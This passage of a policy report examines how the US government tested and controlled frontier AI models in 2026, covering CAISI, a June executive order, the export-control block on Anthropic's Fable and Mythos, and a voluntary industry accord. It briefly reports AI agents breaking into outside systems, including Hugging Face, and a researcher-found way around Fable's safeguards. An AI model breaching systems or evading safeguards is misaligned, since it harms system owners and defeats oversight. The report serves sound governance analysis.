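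The FAA and the Army agreed to close the helicopter route and to suspend visual separation, in which pilots keep clear of other aircraft by looking out for them. But by September 2026, AVweb reported, the board had judged the FAA's replies to 11 of 33 recommendations unacceptable. The biggest dispute is over ADS-B equipment. Aircraft in busy airspace must already broadcast their position, and the board wants them to carry receivers that show other aircraft's broadcasts and sound an alert. In the board's simulations, the receivers would have warned the jet's crew 59 seconds before impact and the helicopter's crew 48 seconds before. The FAA has not said whether it will propose a rule requiring the receivers.

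The FAA and the Army could make the quick changes with their own orders. Requiring receivers takes a regulation or a law and would cost the owners of many aircraft money. The Senate passed a bill in December 2025 that then failed in the House, and the House passed a different one in April 2026. According to WTOP News' *NTSB chair urges Congress to implement safety recommendations* (2026), Congress left for its August recess without a final version, and Homendy complained that the country was "no closer" to fixing many of the safety gaps.

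Congress had also asked the National Academies to examine the airport's airspace. Their first report, published on 18 November 2026, drew on the board's investigation. It found that some of the weaknesses persisted and advised against authorising more flights at the airport until the FAA had published an assessment of safety and capacity. The report was more selective than the board about receivers. UA.News' *US calls for stronger flight safety near Washington* (2026), which relays a report by AeroTime, describes a recommendation that priority for receivers go to aircraft that lack collision-avoidance systems or fly where those systems do not work. Lawmakers were still negotiating whether to require the receivers when the Academies' report came out.

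## The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is the US government's main office for testing AI models, but Congress has not passed a law establishing it. CAISI tests private companies' models with their permission, and it asks experts in other agencies for help but cannot require it. The National Transportation Safety Board, by contrast, can subpoena a manufacturer's records because Congress gave it that power.

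### An office that a secretary can rename

CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's agency for measurement methods and technical standards. According to MeriTalk, it began in 2023, under President Joe Biden, as the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Howard Lutnick, President Trump's Commerce Secretary, renamed it CAISI and made it the AI industry's main point of contact in the government. NIST (2025) noted that it would remain within NIST. In autumn 2026 the administration renamed it again, this time for "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term for AI. Officials could change the name and the mission without Congress because no statute fixed either.

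NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes CAISI's current mission, which is to lead unclassified evaluations of AI capabilities that may threaten national security, above all in cyberattacks and in biological and chemical weapons. CAISI also assesses foreign models, helps industry write voluntary standards and opposes foreign regulation that it considers burdensome. The same office therefore tests American companies' products and defends their interests abroad. Congress took the NTSB out of the Transportation Department to avoid a similar mix of roles.

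Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI in fiscal 2026. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also reports a $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, spread over two years, which brings the 2026 total to about $15 million. That is roughly a sixth of what its British counterpart, AISI, receives, and CAISI has less than a third of AISI's staff. CAISI's staff are well regarded, however, and include Paul Christiano, its head of AI safety, who once led OpenAI's work on aligning models with human intentions.

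### What the developers agree to

EA Crux Project's *US AI Safety Institute* (2025) dates the first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to August 2024. Later that year the American and British institutes jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude model and OpenAI's o1 before release. UK AISI published the o1 results on 18 December 2024.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* says that these build on earlier partnerships, presumably the two from 2024, which CAISI had renegotiated to fit Lutnick's instructions and the White House's AI plan. The administration did not disclose the terms.

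Under the agreements, CAISI may test models before and after public release. Developers also frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards, the measures that make a model refuse dangerous requests. Evaluators need these versions because a refusal shows only that the safeguards worked that time, not whether the model could have fulfilled the request for someone who got past the safeguards.

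All of this access depends on developers' consent. Companies have no legal duty to listen to CAISI, as Transformer points out, so a developer can submit a model late, leave its safeguards on or submit nothing. They still have reasons to agree, since specialists test their models for free and some companies prefer CAISI to the likely alternative, a process run by security agencies. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report from June 2026, describes OpenAI urging officials to preserve CAISI's power. Analysts told the Journal that a security-agency process could change how companies plan releases, since they might fear delays.

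CAISI gives its findings to the developer, who may use them to improve the model, and to other parts of the government. It can also publish them. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models, and most never became public. The announcement of that total did not include how many took place before release or how many led a developer to change something, so the figure measures CAISI's activity but not its effect on developers.

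CAISI has also looked for ways to make consent easier to give or less necessary. In March 2026, it began working with the nonprofit OpenMined on methods for testing AI systems while keeping the data confidential (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). An agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, covers evaluation at the point of purchase. A company that wants to sell to the government has more reason to cooperate than one that only receives a request.

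### Testing GLM-5.2

On 16 June 2026 the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 as an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run, so CAISI did not need Z.ai's permission to test it. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) describes how its staff put the model on their own cloud servers and reproduced two of Z.ai's published results to check the set-up. They then ran nine benchmarks (fixed sets of scored tasks) and compared the results with those of leading American models.

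For the comparison, CAISI depended on the American developers for versions of their models without the public versions' filters. This kept refusals by the filters from hiding what the models could do, though the models still had the refusals that the developers had trained into them. The table gives percentage scores on six of the nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | Anthropic's Mythos Preview | Anthropic's Opus 4.8 | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 |
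|---|---|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench (attacks on browser code) | 21.4 | 57.2 | 38.1 | 40.7 |
| CTF-Archive (hacking puzzles) | 39.3 | 65.6 | 48.4 | 70.5 |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 41.7 | 80.1 | 60.7 | 78.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 75.3 | 89.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 91.4 | 92.9 | 90.9 | 95.5 |
| OTIS AIME 2025 (competition mathematics) | 98.6 | 99.5 | 97.1 | 100.0 |

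ExploitBench gives a model a flawed version of Chrome's JavaScript engine and the patch that fixes the flaw, then asks it to build the most powerful attack it can. The benchmark covers 41 flaws. The score is the share of possible milestones the model reaches, which range from crashing the program to running the attacker's own code.

All four models score close to the maximum on the science and mathematics tests, so those tests hardly separate them. The differences appear in the attack tests and in PortBench, which CAISI wrote and has not published. GLM-5.2 was 6 points behind GPT-5.5 on the public SWE-bench Verified but 36 points behind on PortBench. Z.ai had placed its model between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding ability, but on PortBench CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6. One explanation is that public test questions get into training data, which private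 questions cannot easily do. PortBench may also be harder, which leaves more room for differences to show. Either way, a second evaluator with a different test found a gap that the developer's own tests had missed. Landau defended this kind of redundancy.

Overall, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 about equal to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier. In cyberattacks, it was about equal to Opus 4.6, which was four months older. GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious requests, but none of ten tasks that asked it to build attacks without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models did. The danger is greater than these results suggest, because anyone who runs their own copy of an open-weight model can remove its refusals.

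CAISI finished the assessment on 8 July and released it on 17 July, a month after the model came out. CAISI was quicker with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) appeared on 23 July, a week after Moonshot launched the model and before the company was due to release the weights. The way Moonshot hosted the model limited the tests the two institutes could run, so they reported only a selection.

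In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the best American models, and completed the attack in one of ten attempts. The network had no active defenders and contained a planted route for the attacker, so the one success does not mean the model could break into a well-protected company. On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 never gained the ability to run its own code, which the strongest models managed on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

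### Borrowed experts

Judging whether a model's advice on a nerve agent would work takes chemists with security clearances, and most of those in government work outside CAISI. CAISI reaches them through the Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, a group of experts from several agencies that it convenes. Taskforce members regularly comment on CAISI's work, and evaluators from across the government may take part in the tests. CAISI is supposed to coordinate with agencies including the Departments of Defense, Energy and Homeland Security and the intelligence agencies.

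CAISI cannot order other agencies to lend a chemist or a laboratory. It depends on them most for classified work. The May agreements allow testing in classified environments, but CAISI's mission is to lead the unclassified evaluations. A classified test therefore needs the consent of the developer and, in most cases, of an agency with a secure room and computers to spare.

Pressman and Wildavsky's arithmetic applies here. If a test needed a developer and three agencies to agree, and each had an independent 90% chance of agreeing, the test would go ahead about two-thirds of the time. The taskforce avoids much of this problem because participation is optional. If one agency stays away, CAISI can still run the test, though without that agency's expertise.

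The taskforce could also prevent duplication, since several agencies can use the results of one test and the developer deals with a single office. But on 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order directing the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency to set up their own classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. The Wall Street Journal reported that some officials were upset because they thought this gave a new group work that CAISI was already doing.

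A second set of tests could be useful if the NSA's methods caught what CAISI's missed, but someone would then have to compare the two sets of results. *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026) explains that the order lets the NSA's director decide when to share assessments with developers and researchers.

### Two directors gone and reports held back

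In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI. The White House made him resign four days after he started. Transformer attributes this partly to the administration's feud with Anthropic. Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science, succeeded him.

The announcement of the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI came next, and it disappeared from the government's website within the month. People familiar with the matter told the Journal that White House officials had ordered its removal while they finished the executive order. None of the reports suggests that the agreements ended, but outsiders lost the official record of what the companies had promised.

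In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out the order. CAISI could still test models and brief other agencies. On 30 June, Senator Ted Budd, a North Carolina Republican, asked the White House to let CAISI publish again. He argued that its reports on flaws in the Chinese DeepSeek models had helped companies avoid unsafe software, and that published findings help other researchers.

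The halt was partial, since the reports on GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 came out in July. But both concern Chinese models, and publishing them harmed no American developer. Representative Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, complained in August that even these reports had become narrower. The White House had told CAISI in its AI plan to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party propaganda and to publish the results as appropriate. The GLM-5.2 assessment has sections on capabilities, security and safeguards but none on propaganda or censorship.

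CAISI also continued to issue guidance. By early December, NIST was asking for comments on a draft about measuring "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from using an AI system, and had published practices for handling incidents during training and testing. The statement in the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) that CAISI has stopped publishing its research is therefore too broad. CAISI had stopped publishing only its findings about the models that most Americans use.

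Fall left on 20 July, after three months. The Commerce Department told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that his appointment had always been temporary and that it would name a new director in the coming weeks. Arvind Raman, who had become NIST's director on 30 June, also took over as acting head and was still doing both jobs in November.

The same month, two former officials told the Associated Press that a White House office had recently asked CAISI's staff to report to it informally. They spoke anonymously to protect people who still worked there, and the White House did not answer specific questions about CAISI. CAISI still officially reports to the Commerce Department. Outsiders can check little about the informal arrangement, since nobody has published what the staff must report or whether the White House may change it.

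### Who used the findings

CAISI's test results seem to have had little effect on the most important American decision about an AI model in 2026. When the Commerce Department, CAISI's parent agency, imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, the center had apparently tested the model only days before. Transformer describes the decision as the result of a contest among the president's advisers and several business leaders, in which the evaluations counted for little. The Director of Central Intelligence similarly had access to much of the information but little control over the people who acted on it.

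There is also little public evidence that CAISI changed the models themselves. OpenAI and Anthropic publish a document on the risks and testing of each new model. The documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and for Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities found by AISI and none found by CAISI. Still, the companies decide whom to credit, and CAISI may have given them findings that were too sensitive to publish.

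Derek Johnson gives a more favourable account in *Director of Commerce AI standards office out after three months*. He reported in July that the White House had raised the center's standing and was using its work as a main way to identify which new models were a real advance in cyberattack or other dangerous capabilities. The two accounts can both be right, because officials may want CAISI to assess a model's capabilities without letting that assessment decide what they do.

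### A law, more money or a new home

The simplest remedy is to write CAISI into law. The AI Security and Innovation Act, H.R. 9363, would establish it within NIST and rename it again, as the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House Science Committee approved the bill by 29 votes to 0 on 25 June 2026. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from 2027 to 2032, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money each year.

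Jay Obernolte, the California Republican who wrote the bill, called that sum insufficient. He proposed an amendment for $100 million but withdrew it, explaining that nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. He also withdrew a proposal to lift the cap on how many technical experts CAISI could hire. Transformer attributes the low figure to a House rule that keeps bills from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million.

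The Federation of American Scientists' *A National Center for Advanced AI Reliability and Security* proposes a much larger center, with a budget of $67 million to $155 million a year and another $155 million to $275 million for setup. Part of the money would pay for the center's own secure computing cluster. Some tests require a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and developers have good reason not to give these to an office that foreign spies could break into. The proposal therefore treats money as a way to obtain access. It also asks the White House to study whether the center needs legal powers to access models and subpoena power like the National Transportation Safety Board's to investigate incidents.

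CAISI could also be moved out of NIST. H.R. 9363 calls for a study of making it a separate office within the Commerce Department, and some members of Congress have discussed moving it to the Departments of Energy, State or Defense. Commerce exists to promote economic growth, which can conflict with issuing a warning that would delay a profitable product. The Energy Department has experience with national security work and a supercomputing agreement with AI companies. But a move would take time, and a military or nuclear agency might find it harder to keep developers' trust and to publish anything. Budd thinks NIST's experts have earned that trust.

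The most ambitious plan is the Great American AI Act, a 269-page draft by Obernolte and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts. It would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI, move it out of NIST while keeping it in the Commerce Department, and have it license private auditors. According to Cybersecurity Dive, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have to publish reports on their models' risks and hire one of these auditors to check that they comply.

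This would make part of the access a legal obligation, although the developers would not have to follow the auditors' recommendations. CAISI would gain real power over the auditors, because it could withdraw their licences, but only indirect influence over the developers. The developers would choose and presumably pay their auditors, much as the Army's weapons testers get their money from the managers whose weapons they test. The threat of losing a licence would be the main protection against lenient audits.

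| Bill | What it would do for CAISI | Status |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Establish it in law, authorise $20 million a year, study a move | Approved in committee, 25 June 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Authorise $100 million a year, move it out of NIST, let it license auditors | Discussion draft |
| American Leadership in AI Act (H.R. 8516) | Contains a section on CAISI | Referred to committees |

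The American Institute of Physics's bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no step for H.R. 9363 after the committee's vote. The bill will lapse if it has not passed when this Congress ends in early January 2027. The unanimous vote suggests that hardly anyone objects to CAISI's existence. Funding and the wider package were harder to agree on. Most Democrats found the package's clause overriding state AI laws too broad, and Transformer wrote in July that this left the package with almost no chance of passing.

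Obernolte and Trahan also wrote the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which has caused a similar dispute. By late November, Trahan was rewriting it to override only weaker state laws and to require audits when AI systems help build new models. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that she might go ahead without Obernolte, who had not accepted the changes.

### How close to the White House?

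Some people argue that the informal reporting line to the White House could help CAISI, the Associated Press reports, because working closer to the president could give it more prominence and perhaps more money. A small office deep inside the Commerce Department is easy to ignore, as the decision on Anthropic's models showed. The NSA's history offers some support for the argument, since its director gained authority in 1952 after the agency moved from the Joint Chiefs to the Defense Secretary.

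Critics fear that officials could alter or withhold findings to please the technology industry, or treat every question about AI as a matter of national security and keep the answers secret. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, argued that the administration owed the public an explanation for such consequential decisions and was not giving one. He also expected a focus on security to draw attention away from other risks, such as those to consumers, privacy and civil rights.

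Events in 2026 support the critics. White House officials had already removed a director, taken down an announcement and stopped most publication, all without a formal reporting line. In each case, CAISI's closeness to the White House gave officials a veto over it. The 1952 reform is also a poor comparison, because it gave the NSA's director written authority over the services' codebreakers, whereas an informal request gives CAISI's director no authority over anyone. Such a request may still bring CAISI's results to people who can act on them, but only while those people remain interested.

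A founding law alone would not prevent such interference. The removal of the NTSB's vice chairman suggests that a president could still dismiss the center's director. Requiring the center to report to Congress, as the Pentagon's testing director must, would protect its findings better, because the White House could not then keep them to itself. Congress can also ask about the center's work. In *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), a forecast for clients, the law firm WilmerHale expects the new Democratic majorities to question how CAISI's mission has changed, which models it is testing and whether it has kept its capacity and independence.

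## The 2026 White House efforts to coordinate AI testing

In 2026 the White House took over much of the coordination that CAISI had been attempting from inside the Commerce Department. President Trump ordered a voluntary system for testing models in June, signed a safety accord with six companies in September and announced a task force in October. None of these steps let officials demand a model for testing. But ten days after the June order, the government used its power over exports to make Anthropic withdraw its two strongest models.

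### Section 3 of the June order

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. Most of the order (White House, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, 2026) concerns protecting computer networks and finding software flaws. Section 3, on testing AI models, gave three departments 60 days to design a system together.

| Part in the system | Who has it |
|---|---|
| Designing it | The Treasury, the Defense Department through the NSA's director, and Homeland Security through the head of the government's cybersecurity agency |
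| Advising on the design | The White House chief of staff through the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, and the Commerce Department through NIST's director |
| Deciding which models it covers | The NSA's director, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the science adviser and the cybersecurity agency |
| Submitting models | Developers, if they choose |

The order does not mention CAISI. It names CAISI's parent, NIST, only as the Commerce Department's channel for giving advice, so CAISI had no part in the design unless someone invited it.

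The three departments had to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks. The NSA's director uses it to decide whether a model is strong enough to count as a "covered frontier model", a term the order does not define. The process does not cover biological and chemical weapons, which CAISI also tests for.

The departments also had to design a voluntary framework, under which a developer can:

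1. ask the government whether a model it is building counts as covered;
2. give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners;
3. help choose those partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can strengthen their defences early.

The framework sets 30 days as the maximum period of government access, so a developer that offers three days is still within it. The period ends when the model is released to selected partners, which may be weeks before the public release. In return, the government must protect the developer's trade secrets and limit how officials use the model.

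Under a final clause, section 3 cannot be read as authorizing any mandatory licence or clearance before a model's release. The NSA's director gained command of the armed services' codebreakers in 1952, but this order allows the director only to label a company's model, not to demand the model itself. The clause limits only section 3, though, and a later section preserves departments' existing legal powers, such as the Commerce Department's control over exports.

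The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies possible gaps in such a system. A major developer may decline to take part, the definition of a covered model may be too narrow, or the review may be too short to find the danger. The order also provided no new money. The Treasury had to set up a clearinghouse to keep agencies and companies from searching for the same software flaws twice, but had not specifically requested funds for it in its 2027 budget.

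### The overlap with CAISI

The Wall Street Journal report in Hindustan Times describes the order as a win for Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted security to count for more in model testing. A national security memorandum from the same week left CAISI out of its section on AI threats. A White House spokeswoman said many agencies were contributing to the president's AI plans and working closely together.

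The officials who thought the order duplicated CAISI's work had a point. In 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to let CAISI test models before release, and Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that officials were expected to model the new framework on evaluations already under way. But the classified process could add something, because NSA staff presumably know of attack methods they cannot share with an unclassified office. CAISI also kept testing, and in July it examined OpenAI's GPT-5.6 for the government.

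The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the threshold and decides which models reach it, so no expert outside the agency can catch a mistake. It proposes that federally funded research centres assess the evaluation standards while the agencies keep the final decision. These centres take no money from AI developers and already have secure facilities.

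One suggested centre is the Institute for Defense Analyses. The Pentagon's weapons testers lost access to their data in 2025 when the institute's contract was halted. Such a centre would be independent of the AI companies but would still depend on the department that funds it.

### A framework outsiders cannot read

The White House finished the framework by its deadline of 1 August and briefed companies on 4 August. Semafor reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta had not seen the details before that meeting. The Croatian news site tportal, citing Axios, reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commented on a draft (*Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*). Both accounts can be true if the companies saw a draft but not the final version.

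As of 10 September, the White House had not published the framework, according to CBS News (2026), and it does not appear to have done so since. An official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily publish a document just because it was unclassified. The criteria for covered models and the testing methods would go only to developers and researchers who needed them.

Keeping the tests secret is reasonable, since questions that leak into training data lose their value. It is less clear why the procedure must also be secret, including who submits a model, when, and what the government may do with the results.

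A coalition of groups from the left and the right asked for the framework to be published. Stan (2026) noted in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the preview had largely left out open-source developers. A small company has to decide whether to volunteer for terms it has not read, while a large company that attended the briefing can plan a release around them.

### The block on Fable and Mythos

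On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected partners for defensive security work. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours before the launch trying to break Fable's safeguards. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had told the government the launch date several times and that nobody had objected.

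On the evening of 11 June, Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, called administration officials about its researchers' report of a way around some of the model's safeguards. At least five other companies also called. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials spent hours the next day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., according to a source at the company, a government caller gave it 90 minutes to do so and would not explain the threat.

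The export-control letter arrived shortly before 5:30 p.m. It barred all foreign nationals from using either model, including those living in the United States or working for Anthropic. The company could not reliably check users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone that evening.

The two sides disagree about how serious the problem was. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable to find software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models could find the same flaws and that every model it tested, including the much smaller Haiku 4.5, could write the same code. Anthropic had an interest in this result. But Katie Moussouris, the head of a security company, read the Amazon report at Anthropic's request and also thought the government had overreacted. She said the researchers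 had asked the kind of questions that people defending a network would ask.

Officials blamed Anthropic's attitude for the block. A person familiar with their thinking told Axios that it would not have happened if the company had fixed the problem or paused access instead of dismissing the problem as isolated. David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief AI adviser, said that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to act and that the administration imposed the controls reluctantly, according to Fortune (2026).

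The government may have had another reason. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic said the government never raised the issue. If the report is true, tests of Fable's safeguards could not have reassured the officials, whose concern was access to Mythos. The government did not publish its letter, so outsiders could not check which concern had decided the matter.

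### Command over exports

The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model. The legal basis is uncertain. Reddie explains in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) that export rules traditionally assume a controlled item moves from one country to another. Anthropic's models stay on servers, typically in the United States, and foreign users get only the answers. The government appears to have treated access by a foreigner as an export, wherever that person was.

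The episode shows that the Commerce Department, though not its testing office, CAISI, had a power close to command over the distribution of a model. The department could forbid Anthropic to serve certain customers, but the export controls did not require the company to provide a model, staff or computers for an evaluation.

In practice, though, the block helped the government obtain all three. On 30 June, the day the Commerce Department lifted the controls, Anthropic promised designated agencies expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, technical staff to work with government evaluators, and significant computing power for the evaluators' tests. Cyber Security News (2026) reports that the department's letter that day cited these commitments as its reason for lifting the controls. The department reserved the right to restore the controls if Anthropic broke its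 commitments or circumstances changed.

Anthropic's access agreement still counts as consent, because the company can withdraw it. But Anthropic now knows what can happen in a dispute with the government, since Fable had been unavailable for almost three weeks. One person told Axios that the episode had created "a de-facto licensing regime", because companies would no longer dare to defy the White House.

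### The delay of GPT-5.6

Later in June, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, both in the White House, asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release. After the block on Fable, an official had said that other models did not reach the level of Mythos, but a source now told Axios that GPT-5.6 had "Mythos-like" capability.

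The limited release began on 26 June. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that there were around 20 partners and that the government had to approve each one. OpenAI put it more mildly, writing that it had shared the partners' participation with the government. It also objected to making this the long-term default, because such a process kept the best tools from people who needed them, including network defenders.

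CAISI then tested the model further, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given the "green light" for a wide release two days later. A White House official disputed the term, saying "No such permission is required or granted" and pointing to the order's clause against licensing.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
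|---|---|---|
| Government's method | Export-control letter | Request from two White House offices |
| When it intervened | Three days after release | Before release |
| What prompted it | Amazon's report of a way around safeguards | The model's strength in cyberattacks |
| Restriction on general use | 12 June to 1 July | 26 June to 9 July |
| CAISI's reported part | Tested the old and new safeguards | Tested the model during the limited release |

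### How much the test results counted

In Anthropic's case, the testers' work before the launch counted for little. Weeks of testing had not found a general way around Fable's safeguards, yet a report from one company, Amazon, outweighed that result within a day. The report did reveal a fault, since Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also refuses more harmless coding requests. But a government with a settled process could have asked its own testers how serious the fault was before acting.

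When CAISI did examine the question, it reportedly sided more with Anthropic. Anthropic wrote that CAISI's researchers had tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that is right, CAISI thought highly of the same safeguards whose weakness had alarmed other officials. The White House had told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments, so the public has only the word of Anthropic, which has a stake in the result.

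Axios reported on 27 June that the Pentagon and the NSA still had to agree to Fable's return, although other agencies had judged it safe. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick similarly wanted to be sure that every relevant part of the government had tested and approved GPT-5.6.

Giving several agencies a veto improves the chance of catching a dangerous model but also delays more of the safe ones. Suppose each agency misses 40% of dangerous models, like the evaluators in the earlier example, and wrongly objects to 10% of safe ones. If three agencies judge independently and any of them can stop a release, only 6.4% of dangerous models get through, but 27% of safe ones are held up. This may be worthwhile for models that could do great harm. It is less worthwhile if the agencies rely on the same test, because the extra vetoes then catch fewer additional dangerous models, while each agency may still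 object to safe ones for its own reasons.

The GPT-5.6 release is better evidence that CAISI's results mattered, because the model was widely released after CAISI tested it. But the White House denied that any approval had taken place, and CAISI did not publish its findings, so outsiders cannot tell whether a bad result would have held the model back.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on 4 October to coordinate federal work on AI. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, whose job already involves coordinating agencies he does not command. The vice chairs are Andrew Ferguson, head of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. None of the four works for the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI.

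The White House has released little information about the Super Intelligence Force, so its charter is known mainly through press reports. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the group is to examine biological threats and risks to sectors including finance, energy, transport, farming and water. Its report to Trump is supposed to cover civil liberties, standards for advanced models, and the harm that excessive regulation could do. Vice President JD Vance and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth are members.

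The Force has 120 days to report, so its deadline is 1 February 2027 if the count began with the announcement. It cannot make rules. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026) describes its task as recommending what role the government should play and how agencies could respond better to AI incidents under their existing powers. The charter also reportedly proposes studying whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about security breaches and attempts to get around their safeguards. Such a requirement would give officials information that companies now provide voluntarily.

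Some members have legal powers in their own agencies. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that Ferguson has opened an FTC investigation into several leading AI companies for possible unfair or deceptive practices. The investigation follows a series of incidents in which AI agents broke into outside systems, including those of the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July. The law firm expects the investigation to compel executives to testify and companies to hand over documents. This power to compel records resembles the accident investigators' subpoenas, but its purpose is to establish whether a company broke the law, and it does not give CAISI a model to test.

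Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the bills to strengthen CAISI, objected that the Force had no lasting strategy backed by Congress. Another Democrat, Josh Gottheimer, questioned whether it would protect anyone or merely serve as public relations. The Force did not meet until late October, so there is little yet to judge it by.

### The accord of six companies

On 29 September, five days before he announced the Force, Trump signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence" with leading technology companies. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists safety policies, risk reviews, audits and third-party evaluations among the voluntary commitments. The companies also agreed to four layers of control:

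- Internal controls track a model during training and use. They look for dangers in cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and are meant to stop the model from entering computer systems it should not.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes faults.
- An outside auditor checks the controls independently.
- An independent committee of the company's board reads the audit reports and makes sure that management acts on them.

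On 3 December, members of the government's AI task force met representatives of SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic to set dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the White House's account of those dates.

| Date | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for putting internal controls in place |
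| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum standards for the internal controls, and aim to have an independent board committee meet to review compliance |

The accord's dates make it easier to check, since anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. The board committee wording is weaker because a company that only has to "aim" for a meeting cannot clearly miss the deadline. Baker Botts notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, though Trump called it "morally binding". The companies accepted their obligations by choice, whereas the law requires the transport secretary to answer the accident investigators' recommendations and explain any refusal.

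The auditor's main task is also narrower than a pre-deployment evaluation. An auditor can find that a company's monitoring works as designed without establishing how much the model could help an attacker. The audit reports go to the company's board, and the terms Baker Botts lists do not include sending them to CAISI or publishing them. Companies outside the accord are not covered.

### Is voluntary coordination enough?

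The administration argues that mandatory rules would slow down an industry that American security and prosperity depend on. Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high". Sacks warned that an overzealous testing process could delay useful models, whichever office ran it. Ferguson added that large companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep out smaller competitors. Informal arrangements are also quicker to change, which matters when models can become too capable for a test within months.

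The record offers some support for a voluntary approach. For about two years, OpenAI and Anthropic have let the government test models before release, though no law requires it. In June, Anthropic refused a request to withdraw a model, but it had already let officials test that model. A mandatory system might not have given officials access any sooner, and it might have made the companies less willing to lend staff.

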